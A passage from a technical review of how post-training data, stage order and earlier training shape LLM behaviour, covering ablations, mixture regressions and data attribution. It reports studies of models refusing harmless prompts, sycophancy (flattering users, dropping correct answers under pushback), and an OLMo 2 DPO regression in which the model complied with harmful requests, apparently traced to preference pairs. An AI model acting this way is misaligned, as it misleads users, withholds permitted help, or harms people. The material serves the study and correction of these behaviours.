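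Only the full mix had several seeds. Its average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 over five runs at 8B, and from 70.0 to 72.6 over three runs at 70B. The table uses the best of the five 8B runs for the full mix but the only reported score for each reduced mix, so the comparison slightly favours the full mix. Removing components lowered the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points, much more than the 0.3-point range between seeds at 8B. Drops of that size at 70B would be smaller than the 2.6-point range between seeds. Scores on individual tests probably vary more than the average, so changes of about a point on a single test deserve little weight.

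### Changing the Olmo 3 recipe

Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest. A leave-one-out study can only support that for one mix, and two add-one-in studies from the development of Olmo 3 suggest that it doesn't hold everywhere. Ettinger and colleagues took a base mix of 100,000 examples and added data from one category at a time, up to another 100,000 examples in the reasoning study. They did this for a reasoning mix and again for an instruct mix. These are the results for safety data:

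| Test | Reasoning mix | With safety data | Instruct mix | With safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 39.2 | 40.9 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 31.7 | 23.2 | 14.0 |
| IFEval | 35.7 | 40.9 | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 19.0 | 33.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Safety data raised the average for the reasoning mix and lowered it for the instruct mix. The reasoning mix probably gained because it had no ordinary chat, so almost any conversational data would have helped with AlpacaEval. Adding safety data also increased the total amount of training, and the two studies started from different versions of OLMo 2. Coding scores dropped in both, but adding instruction-following data to the instruct mix lowered HumanEval almost as much, to 14.6, so the drop may not be specific to safety data.

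A leave-one-out study of the preference data shows how badly the costs can fail to add up. DPO on a mix of 100,000 pairs raised the average over nine tests from 50.1 to 54.3, a gain of 4.2 points. Ettinger and colleagues then removed the prompts of one domain at a time:

| Domain removed | Average | Change | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | – | 68.5 |
| Code | 53.6 | −0.7 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 54.4 | +0.1 | 67.0 |
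| Science | 52.8 | −1.5 | 60.0 |
| Chat | 53.1 | −1.2 | 59.3 |
| Instruction following | 50.3 | −4.0 | 48.3 |
| Safety | 51.0 | −3.3 | 51.0 |
| Miscellaneous and prompts not used in SFT | 48.3 | −6.0 | 38.6 |

The changes add up to a loss of 16.6 points, about four times the 4.2 points that DPO had gained. If the table is taken at face value, safety prompts account for 3.3 of those 4.2 points. More than half of the excess comes from HumanEval, which fell by 17.5 points without the safety prompts but by only 2.6 without the code prompts. Giving code prompts a larger share of the mix also lowered the HumanEval score, to 51.7. Safety prompts seem unlikely to improve programming ability, and someone should read the failed answers before looking for an explanation. They may be programs in the wrong format. Without HumanEval, the changes still add up to a loss of about 7.5 points, against a gain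 of 4.9, so the domains do seem to depend on one another.

The experiment with RL before and after DPO is a real four-cell design. RL produced similar average gains in both cases, and the interaction for the ten-test average is only −0.4, but the interaction is much larger on some individual tests.

| Test | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
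| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | −0.4 |
| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | −3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | −4.6 |

On BigBench-Hard, DPO and RLVR each lowered the score slightly when used alone, but together they raised it by 2.7 points. Someone running only an add-one-in study would have wrongly expected the full recipe, which uses both, to lose points. On LiveCodeBench, RLVR raised the score after SFT but lowered it after DPO. BigBench-Hard has about 6,500 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the interaction between DPO and RLVR there, but variation between training seeds might. The RL prompts also differed slightly between runs, because the developers filtered out those that each starting model could already solve. They found that the SFT model did about as well with either set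 of prompts, so this is a minor concern.

Another set of four cells compares training with neither, either or both of two sources of preference data. One source pairs a large model's response with a small model's, and the other pairs the responses GPT-4.1 picked as best and worst of several. Each source alone raised the nine-test average, from 51.9 to 57.6 and 57.4, and together they raised it to 60.4. Ettinger and colleagues call the gains complementary, which is fair, although the combined gain is 2.7 points less than the sum of the separate gains.

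IFEval scores followed a different pattern, falling from 83.2 to 78.6 with the large-and-small pairs alone and to 82.3 with the GPT-judged pairs alone, but only to 83.0 with both. Nearly all of the 4.6-point loss with the large-and-small pairs disappeared when the developers added the GPT-judged pairs. The Olmo 3 tables give one score per recipe and no spread across training seeds, so this effect is worth following up but not established.

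### Regressions over many mixtures

A regression offers a compromise between a handful of ablations and a full factorial. The investigator trains on a varied sample of mixtures and fits

$$y(M) = \mu + \sum_i \beta_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} z_i z_j + \varepsilon$$

where $y(M)$ is the score after training on mixture $M$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the mixture contains source $i$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ are interactions between pairs of sources, and leaving them out gives an additive model. With seven sources, the additive model has 8 coefficients to estimate and the pairwise model has 29, compared with 128 possible recipes.

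Siboni and Rostami (2026) ran the largest study of this kind for instruction data, *A helps B while B hurts A*. They generated eight types of task from 110 papers on motor control, including definitions, critiques of a study's methods and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. In each of 751 runs, they trained a LoRA adapter on 6,000 examples, divided equally among some of the task types, then tested the model on types it had not trained on.

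For Qwen3-32B, an additive regression explained 77% of the variance in accuracy on unseen mixtures, and adding interaction terms raised this to 84%. The figures for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model were 75% and 85%. On a second set of papers, with about a tenth as many test questions, adding interaction terms lowered the variance explained from 56% to 52%, probably because there was too little data to estimate 21 more coefficients.

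Interactions can matter even when an additive model fits well. In the worked example, an additive regression on the four scores gives losses of 3.5 and 2.5 points, the same as the Shapley values, and predicts every score to within 0.75 points. It explains 89% of the variance, although the interaction accounts for half of the 6-point loss. Siboni and Rostami's results are therefore compatible with quite large interactions in particular mixtures.

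In the regression, critiques were the one clearly harmful source. Replacing an average source with critiques lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points. Dropping critiques and two other types raised that accuracy from 22% to 34%. Training on definitions improved performance on multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions slightly reduced performance on definitions, so the similarity between two tasks is a poor guide to whether training on one will harm the other.

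Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before training the test mixtures, which makes this evidence stronger than most ablations. Over eight comparisons, their predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change. A random 24 of the runs were enough to choose mixtures almost as well as the full set, using about 22 GPU-hours for the 32B model.

Siboni and Rostami's regression still has some of the problems of a simple ablation. Because the total is fixed at 6,000 examples, removing one source means adding more of the others, so each coefficient measures the effect of replacing that source with the others. An automated rule scored the open answers by text similarity. When they looked only at single-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained but two others disappeared or reversed, which suggests that they were partly measuring changes in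 answer format.

The results carried over well between model sizes. Effects estimated separately at four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with those at 32 billion, so a small model may be a useful stand-in for a larger one. But the correlation was lowest for the 8B model, so a stand-in closer in size isn't necessarily better. Effects from the second set of papers agreed much less, with correlations of at most 0.55, so a new set of data probably needs its own runs.

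Interactions may also change with the amount of data. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, trained on 51 mixtures drawn from five tasks. Programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. Mixtures of one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and mixtures of three with larger ones.

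Most other regressions of this kind are used to find a good mixture, not to explain a loss. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to small SFT runs and used it to set the share of each domain. The resulting loss in each domain was on average 0.66% higher than the best from an exhaustive search. *RegMix-D* (2026) used 128 models with a million parameters each to choose pretraining data for a model with a billion, and did better on average than an earlier method that used four times as much compute for its small models. A method can find a good mixture without estimating each source's effect correctly, since several quite different mixtures may score about equally well.

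*Olmix* (2026) compared fitting one regression to the average of all tasks, one to each family of tasks and one to each task, and the per-task regressions fitted best. A source that helps coding but hurts recall of facts can have a coefficient near zero for the average, so an investigator trying to explain losses should fit capability, refusals and calibration separately, and preferably each test within them.

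All of these regressions also leave out the order in which the model trains on the examples in a mixture. In a separate experiment, Siboni and Rostami found that changing only the order of the same examples could change accuracy when one of the harmful sources was among them.

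## Order, amount and earlier training as hidden causes

An ablation that changes exactly one component and uses many seeds and questions can still lead researchers to the wrong cause. The effect it measures may depend on the order of the stages, on how long an earlier stage ran, or on what the model had learned before post-training began. Most ablations hold all three fixed, so they don't reveal their influence. Detecting it requires an extra experiment, usually a small one.

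### The order of two stages

Siboni and Rostami changed the order of examples within a single run. Changing the order of whole training stages can matter much more. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wanted models to refuse both questions they can't answer and dangerous requests. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on two datasets, one for each kind of refusal, trying both orders and a shuffled mix. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and the last column is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

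| Refusal training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA, correct | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 59.6 |
| Safety only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 57.5 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 74.8 |
| Shuffled together | 55.4 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 16.0 |

Training on safety data first seriously damaged the model's general abilities, while training on knowledge data first mostly preserved them. Suppose two investigators each run a leave-one-out study on GSM8K. The one with the safety-first recipe finds that dropping the knowledge data raises the score by 15 points and dropping the safety data raises it by 7, so both datasets look harmful. The one with the knowledge-first recipe finds that dropping the knowledge data lowers the score by 16 points and dropping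 the safety data lowers it by 24, so both look helpful. Neither has made a mistake, because the effect of each dataset depends on the training order. The notation $C(S)$ treats the cost of a recipe as depending only on which components it contains, but here the same two components lower the score by 30 points in one order and not at all in the other. Shapley values don't help, because they rely on the finished recipe being the same whatever order the components were added in.

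Son and colleagues suggest that when safety training comes first, it suppresses responses broadly before knowledge training can make the refusals selective. The Llama results don't fit this explanation very well. After safety training alone, the model refused fewer harmless prompts than before, as one would expect from a dataset designed to reduce needless refusals. A simpler reading is that knowledge training makes the model refuse too much, and safety training corrects this if it comes afterwards.

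Refusal also accounts for some of the apparent loss of ability. The Llama model was correct on 83% of the TriviaQA questions it answered after knowledge-first training and 84% after safety-first training, so the 15-point gap comes from answering fewer questions. Qwen2.5-7B, however, refused equally often under both orders, but its accuracy was about 4 points lower when safety came first. The published results don't include refusals on MMLU or GSM8K, or any repeat runs, though a 31-point gap on GSM8K is probably too large to be seed variation.

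Researchers can test for an order effect by training both sequences from the same checkpoint, ideally with a run on a shuffled mix as well. Three stages have six possible orders, which may be too many to train, but swapping two neighbouring stages is a reasonable start.

### How long an earlier stage ran

Developers often start reinforcement learning from whichever SFT checkpoint scores best. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this practice on two coding models. Using three seeds, they fine-tuned each base model on 5,000 programming problems with written reasoning, saved checkpoints after different numbers of epochs, and gave each checkpoint the same 400 steps of RLVR.

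In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. The peak is the highest score during RLVR, measured with 20 attempts at each of 40 problems. The scores in the other columns are based on 128 attempts per problem.

| Model | SFT epochs | Pass@1 before RLVR | Peak pass@10 during RLVR | Pass@10 before RLVR | Pass@10 after RLVR |
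|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| | 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| | 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| | 5.8 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The Qwen checkpoint that looked best before RLVR was the worst afterwards, though this ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. The peak scores, which fall from 0.806 to 0.481, exaggerate the difference, since the gap between one epoch and 5.8 epochs is only 0.044 in the fuller evaluation after training. The two evaluations are also hard to reconcile. In one seed, the one-epoch model stayed within 5% of its peak until the end of training, yet the average afterwards was 0.597.

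The same RLVR lowered pass@10 from 0.700 to 0.553 after 5.8 epochs of SFT but by only 0.017 after 1.9 epochs, so most of the larger drop depended on the extra SFT. Someone who had only the 5.8-epoch checkpoint would blame RLVR, and leaving RLVR out would recover the loss. The extra SFT had raised pass@10 before RLVR, so a test at that point would have counted it as an improvement.

The mistaken diagnosis would also lead to the wrong repair. When Aphale and Liu added a KL penalty to RLVR, peak pass@10 fell further, from 0.527 to 0.461 in the one seed they tried. They tested only one penalty strength, so another might work. Stopping SFT at 1.9 epochs instead of 5.8, however, raised the final score by 0.090.

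Their explanation starts from how the RLVR algorithm, GRPO, learns. It samples a group of eight attempts at a problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8$$

The share of groups that give the model no training signal is 19% at the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's starting pass rate of 0.187, and 50% at a pass rate of 0.083. By step 200 of one run, the pass rate had dropped to 0.020, where the share is 85%. Problems vary in difficulty, so the true shares are probably higher. Longer SFT had already made the model's attempts more alike, and RLVR increased the similarity further.

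This better explains why the run never recovered than why the pass rate fell, since most groups were still informative at the start. Variety alone isn't enough either. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give every possible token a little probability, made the 5.8-epoch model's outputs more varied, but that model's peak pass@10 was the lowest of all, at 0.214.

An investigator can check for this kind of effect by running the later stage on models that went through the earlier stage for different lengths of time. If the later stage lowers performance by the same amount each time, its measured effect doesn't depend on how long the earlier stage ran, at least over the range tested.

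### Instructions in the base model

Other base models besides Olmo 3 have already had some training as an assistant. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data during mid-training. For coding models, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic data, which includes records of a model using tools to finish a long task.

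Ettinger and colleagues publish the full mid-training mix for Olmo 3. Of its 100 billion tokens, about 8.3 billion are reasoning traces, 5 billion come from Flan (an older collection of instruction tasks), and 1.1 billion come from an expanded version of Tülu 3's SFT data. The expanded Tülu 3 data contains about 1.45 million documents, more than Tülu 3 used for SFT. The developers joined the messages with blank lines instead of chat markers, which makes the overlap with SFT data easy to miss.

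If a developer removes a batch of instruction examples from SFT and an unwanted behaviour stays, those examples may still have caused it, because the base model may have learned it from the same examples during mid-training. A proper test would remove them from both stages, or start SFT from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. Testing earlier checkpoints for the behaviour takes much less compute, and two studies from late 2026 did this for sycophancy.

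### Where sycophancy begins

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Researchers have mostly blamed preference training for it, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models with three benchmarks. The benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how often it flatters people who ask for personal advice. The scores are percentages for the base, SFT, preference-trained and final checkpoints, in that order.

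| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Flattery in advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role. The 92% is a little misleading, because it includes the base model's score. Tülu 3's score for siding with users' opinions rose 19.9 points from the base model, and DPO accounts for 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

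The table also leaves out SmolLM3's mid-training checkpoint, which abandoned right answers at a rate of 24.5%. SFT started from that checkpoint and more than doubled the rate, to 53.4%. Comparing the SFT model only with the base model, whose rate was 65.9%, makes SFT appear to improve the rate.

Yang and colleagues then scored the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. On average, SFT and preference data scored about the same in two of the three families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. These scores are weaker evidence than the benchmarks. DPO learns from the contrast between two responses, so an average over examples is a poor measure of what the model learns, and in all three families the preferred responses scored higher than the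 rejected ones. Much of the SFT data was generated by models that had been through preference training, so preference training could be an indirect cause that no ablation of these recipes would reveal.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints of 30 models from early pretraining to release. They used 240 short moral stories, such as one in which the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict on each story, then had the user disagree, question the answer, or make a neutral remark, and asked the model for a second verdict.

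The neutral remark is an important control because a model can drop the planted verdict without any pressure. OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage. Yang and colleagues didn't subtract a similar baseline in their test of abandoned answers, so the high scores for base models may partly reflect inconsistency.

After subtracting the neutral rate, Huang and Cai found that disagreement made the OLMo 3 7B model abandon its verdict an extra 24% of the time at the end of that stage. The figure rose to 59% within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data enters the mix. Huang and Cai can't say that instruction data caused the jump, because the rest of the mix changed at the same time. Repeating mid-training without that data would settle the question. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised the figure from 10% to 27%, while K2-Horizon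 3.7B yielded from its earliest public checkpoint. Across 29 models, the typical change between the base and final versions was 11 points, in either direction. Huang and Cai conclude that in most of these models, post-training adjusts a tendency that already exists. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the tendency to SFT, which is itself part of post-training.

Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions each released model yields on from its earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how those checkpoints behave without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another model trained from the same Llama base removed 19%. A checkpoint saved just before the final one would predict well even if DPO had done nothing, so the change during DPO is better evidence of DPO's effect. On a similar measure, OLMo 3 7B Instruct rose from 53%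 after SFT to 92% after DPO, but OLMo 3 7B Think rose only from 89% to 91%. Preference data may therefore have little effect on how much a model yields but still, in some recipes, largely determine which questions it yields on.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points to a similar split between the effects of pretraining and post-training inside the network. It compares attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Seven of the ten heads that most strongly carry the user's opinion are the same in both, but post-training amplifies their effect. In a case like this, the behaviour can't be attributed to pretraining or post-training alone.

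### Base models that are easier to damage

Earlier training can also change how much harm the same fine-tuning does. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving as it trained on more text, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the drop. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens.

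This comparison is also confounded, because the checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate (the size of each update) shrank as the number of tokens grew. To address this, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with a learning rate that decayed to zero. The models trained on more text still lost more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

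Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, emphasize the learning-rate decay itself more. Lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes a model "sharper", meaning small random changes to its weights alter its predictions more. SmolLM3's learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then dropped, and forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly at the drop. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

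Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with and without learning rate decay. At 8 billion parameters, the model without decay scored 0.8 points below the best decayed model before SFT and 1.1 points above it afterwards. At 1 billion parameters, the advantage after SFT was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. In a second 8-billion-parameter experiment, which added mid-training, the model whose learning rate decayed only during mid-training scored best before SFT, but after SFT it scored 2.5 points below a model with no decay in either stage.

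An ablation of the SFT data would miss all of this, because every version starts from the same base model. A successful repair could also mislead developers about the cause. Rofin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate in SFT reduced forgetting even when they compared models at the same training loss, so a developer who made this change might reasonably conclude that the SFT settings were at fault. Running the same SFT from a checkpoint saved before the decay would show how much of the performance loss depends on the base model.

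### From one model family to another

All of these hidden causes differ between model families, so an attribution that is right for one may be wrong for another. In the two-refusal experiment, putting safety first lowered GSM8K scores by 31 points for Llama, 10 for Qwen and 6 for Gemma, compared with the other order. It also increased refusals of harmless prompts by 60, 48 and 52 points respectively, a more consistent effect. Both effects had the same direction in all three families, but an estimate of lost mathematical ability based on Llama would have been about five times too high for Gemma.

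The difference between the two coding models may come more from starting ability than from model family. DeepSeek-Coder solved 35 to 41% of problems on a single attempt before RLVR, so few of its groups would have contained only failures. Training it on problems where its pass rate is as low as Qwen's would test this. If it also collapsed, developers could apply a rule about pass rates to other models, which would be more useful than a finding about Qwen alone.

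An attribution may not carry over even between models that share a base. Meta's instruct model and Hermes 3 both come from Llama 3.1 8B, yet on the peanut story the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model and from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3. The stage that appears responsible also varies between families. RLVR added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions but only 1.5 to Tülu 3's, while most of SmolLM3's increase came during mid-training. Before applying an attribution to a new family, a developer should at least repeat the original comparison in that family, which for an order effect takes only one run in each order.

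## Tracing a change to training examples

An ablation can show that a dataset caused a change in behaviour, but testing each example this way is impractical because a dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of them. OLMo 2 7B, for example, was trained with DPO on 378,000 preference pairs, so testing the removal of each pair would mean retraining the model 378,000 times. With data attribution, the investigator ranks the examples by how much each is estimated to have contributed to the change, removes or edits the top ones, and retrains the model a few times at most.

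### Four ways to rank examples

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $f$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a set of refusals. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the influence of example $z$ on $f$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

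where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for its training loss on $z$. Training on $z$ moves the weights so as to reduce this loss, and the influence is large if the same movement raises $f$. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change, so $H^{-1}$ allows for how firmly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. With 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example with EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part from much smaller matrices.

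Methods that need less compute leave out $H$ and compare gradients directly. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) explains that TracIn multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the test examples at several checkpoints and adds up the results. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) groups LESS with TracIn. LESS works similarly but takes its gradients from a small LoRA adapter.

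A probe uses activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers as it reads text. The investigator finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to the behaviour, then ranks examples by how far their activations point in that direction. A language-model judge reads each example and scores it against a description of the behaviour, so it needs no access to the model being studied.

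All three need someone to name the behaviour first, but sparse autoencoders don't. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features match recognisable concepts, such as refusing or writing in bold, so the investigator can look for whichever features separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

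Probes and influence functions are more closely related than they look. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from an influence function in which $f$ is the strength of a direction $v$ in the activations. They then replace $H$ with the identity matrix and ignore how an update made for one text carries over to another. With one further approximation, the score becomes

$$\text{score}(x,y) = v^{\top}\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

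where $a$ is the activation, $y$ the training response to prompt $x$, and $y'$ the response the model would have given anyway. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 142 seconds with this formula. Leaving out $y'$ as well reduced it to 57. These are drastic simplifications, so the case for probes has to rest on what happens after retraining.

### Why a ranking is not enough

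Attribution methods rank some training examples highest even if no particular examples caused the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (2026), a test of influence functions on pretraining data, found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the test prompt. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a keyword search that doesn't use the model does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

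Many of these benchmarks test whether a method can find examples already known to be relevant. Real training data doesn't come with relevant examples labelled, so *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses problematic examples that the researchers planted. Finding a planted example shows that a method can recognise it, but not that the example affected the model.

Testing whether the top-ranked examples caused a change requires retraining from the same starting point without them, then comparing the result with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this unusually thoroughly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, with 12 training runs for each condition. They fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 45% of a set of broader questions. Removing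 a random fifth of the examples barely changed that figure. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%.

So the ranking carried causal information, but removing a fifth of the data changed the result by only about 5 points. The remaining examples could cause most of the same damage. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

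Paulo and colleagues also show that recognising bad examples is not enough. On an even mix of good and bad advice, the harm classifier WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), while EK-FAC was less accurate (0.917). Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. The examples with the most effect also differed between model families and sizes, and a ranking worked best on the model that produced it.

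### A safety regression in OLMo 2

The clearest success on data that nobody had tampered with comes from Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.) After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with certain harmful requests that its SFT checkpoint had refused, but only when the request came with an extra instruction about the form of the answer. Xiao and Aranguri traced the change in five steps:

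1. They collected 150 prompts on which the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint sometimes complied.
2. They ran both responses to each prompt through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the old response's average from the new one's. The mean of these differences is the probe:

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left[a(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - a(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}})\right]$$

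3. They computed the same kind of difference for every preference pair, subtracting the rejected response $y_i^-$ from the preferred one $y_i^+$:

$$d_i = a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)$$

4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of $d_i$ and $v$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed.
5. They removed or edited the top-ranked pairs, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and measured harmful responses on 120 other prompts, taken from real conversations.

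Before step 5, they added the probe direction to the SFT checkpoint's activations as it generated text. The checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests that included the extra instruction, but its behaviour hardly changed on requests without it. This shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the preference data taught the model to behave this way.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, with similarities of 0.57 to 0.59, the preferred response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, with similarities of −0.57 to −0.63, the preferred response refused such a request and the rejected one complied. Because the data contained examples favoring each behavior, the ranking was not enough to predict which behavior the model would learn.

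| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable change in GSM8K or IFEval |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Slightly lower GSM8K score |
| Drop every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in GSM8K |

Removing the pairs gives the cleanest evidence of cause. They make up 8% of the data but account for well over half of the harmful responses. Swapping them has a larger effect because it also trains the model to refuse, so the extra 15 points aren't evidence that the original pairs caused more of the harmful responses than the first row indicates.

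The 84% is harder to compare. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri tried four ways of choosing the worst four models. Each way chose a different set, and the 84% comes from removing the most effective set. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000. This is cruder than removing 30,000, but a developer might well prefer it because it needs no decisions about individual pairs.

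The side effects on over-refusal are uncertain. Xiao and Aranguri write in their main text that filtering did not hurt XSTest scores, but they say in an appendix that both filtering and swapping slightly increased over-refusal.

They also compared the probe with an adapted version of LESS and with GPT-5-mini, which judged how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. Both did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed, but the probe did best when 30,000 were removed. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

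The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 and, for each one, generated 100 responses from each checkpoint with the extra instruction and 100 without it. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. LESS also used the 150 prompts, but the judge didn't require them, so the judge could easily have been the cheapest of the three methods for a single behaviour.

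### Predicting changes from the Dolci data

Xiao and Aranguri began with a behaviour they had already noticed, whereas Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what DPO would teach before running it. They used Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from one of the model's layers.

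They grouped features that tended to be active together into concepts, and grouped preference pairs whose responses involved similar concepts. For each pair $i$ and concept $m$, they measured how much more the concept's features appeared in the preferred response than in the rejected one, $u_{i,m}$. The predicted lesson about concept $m$ for a group of pairs is

$$\bar{u}_m^{\,\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_m^{\,\text{outside}}$$

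where the bars mark averages over the pairs inside the group and over all the others. The second term is needed because preferred responses are often longer, and longer responses activate more features whatever they are about. Bhalla and colleagues kept only effects that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

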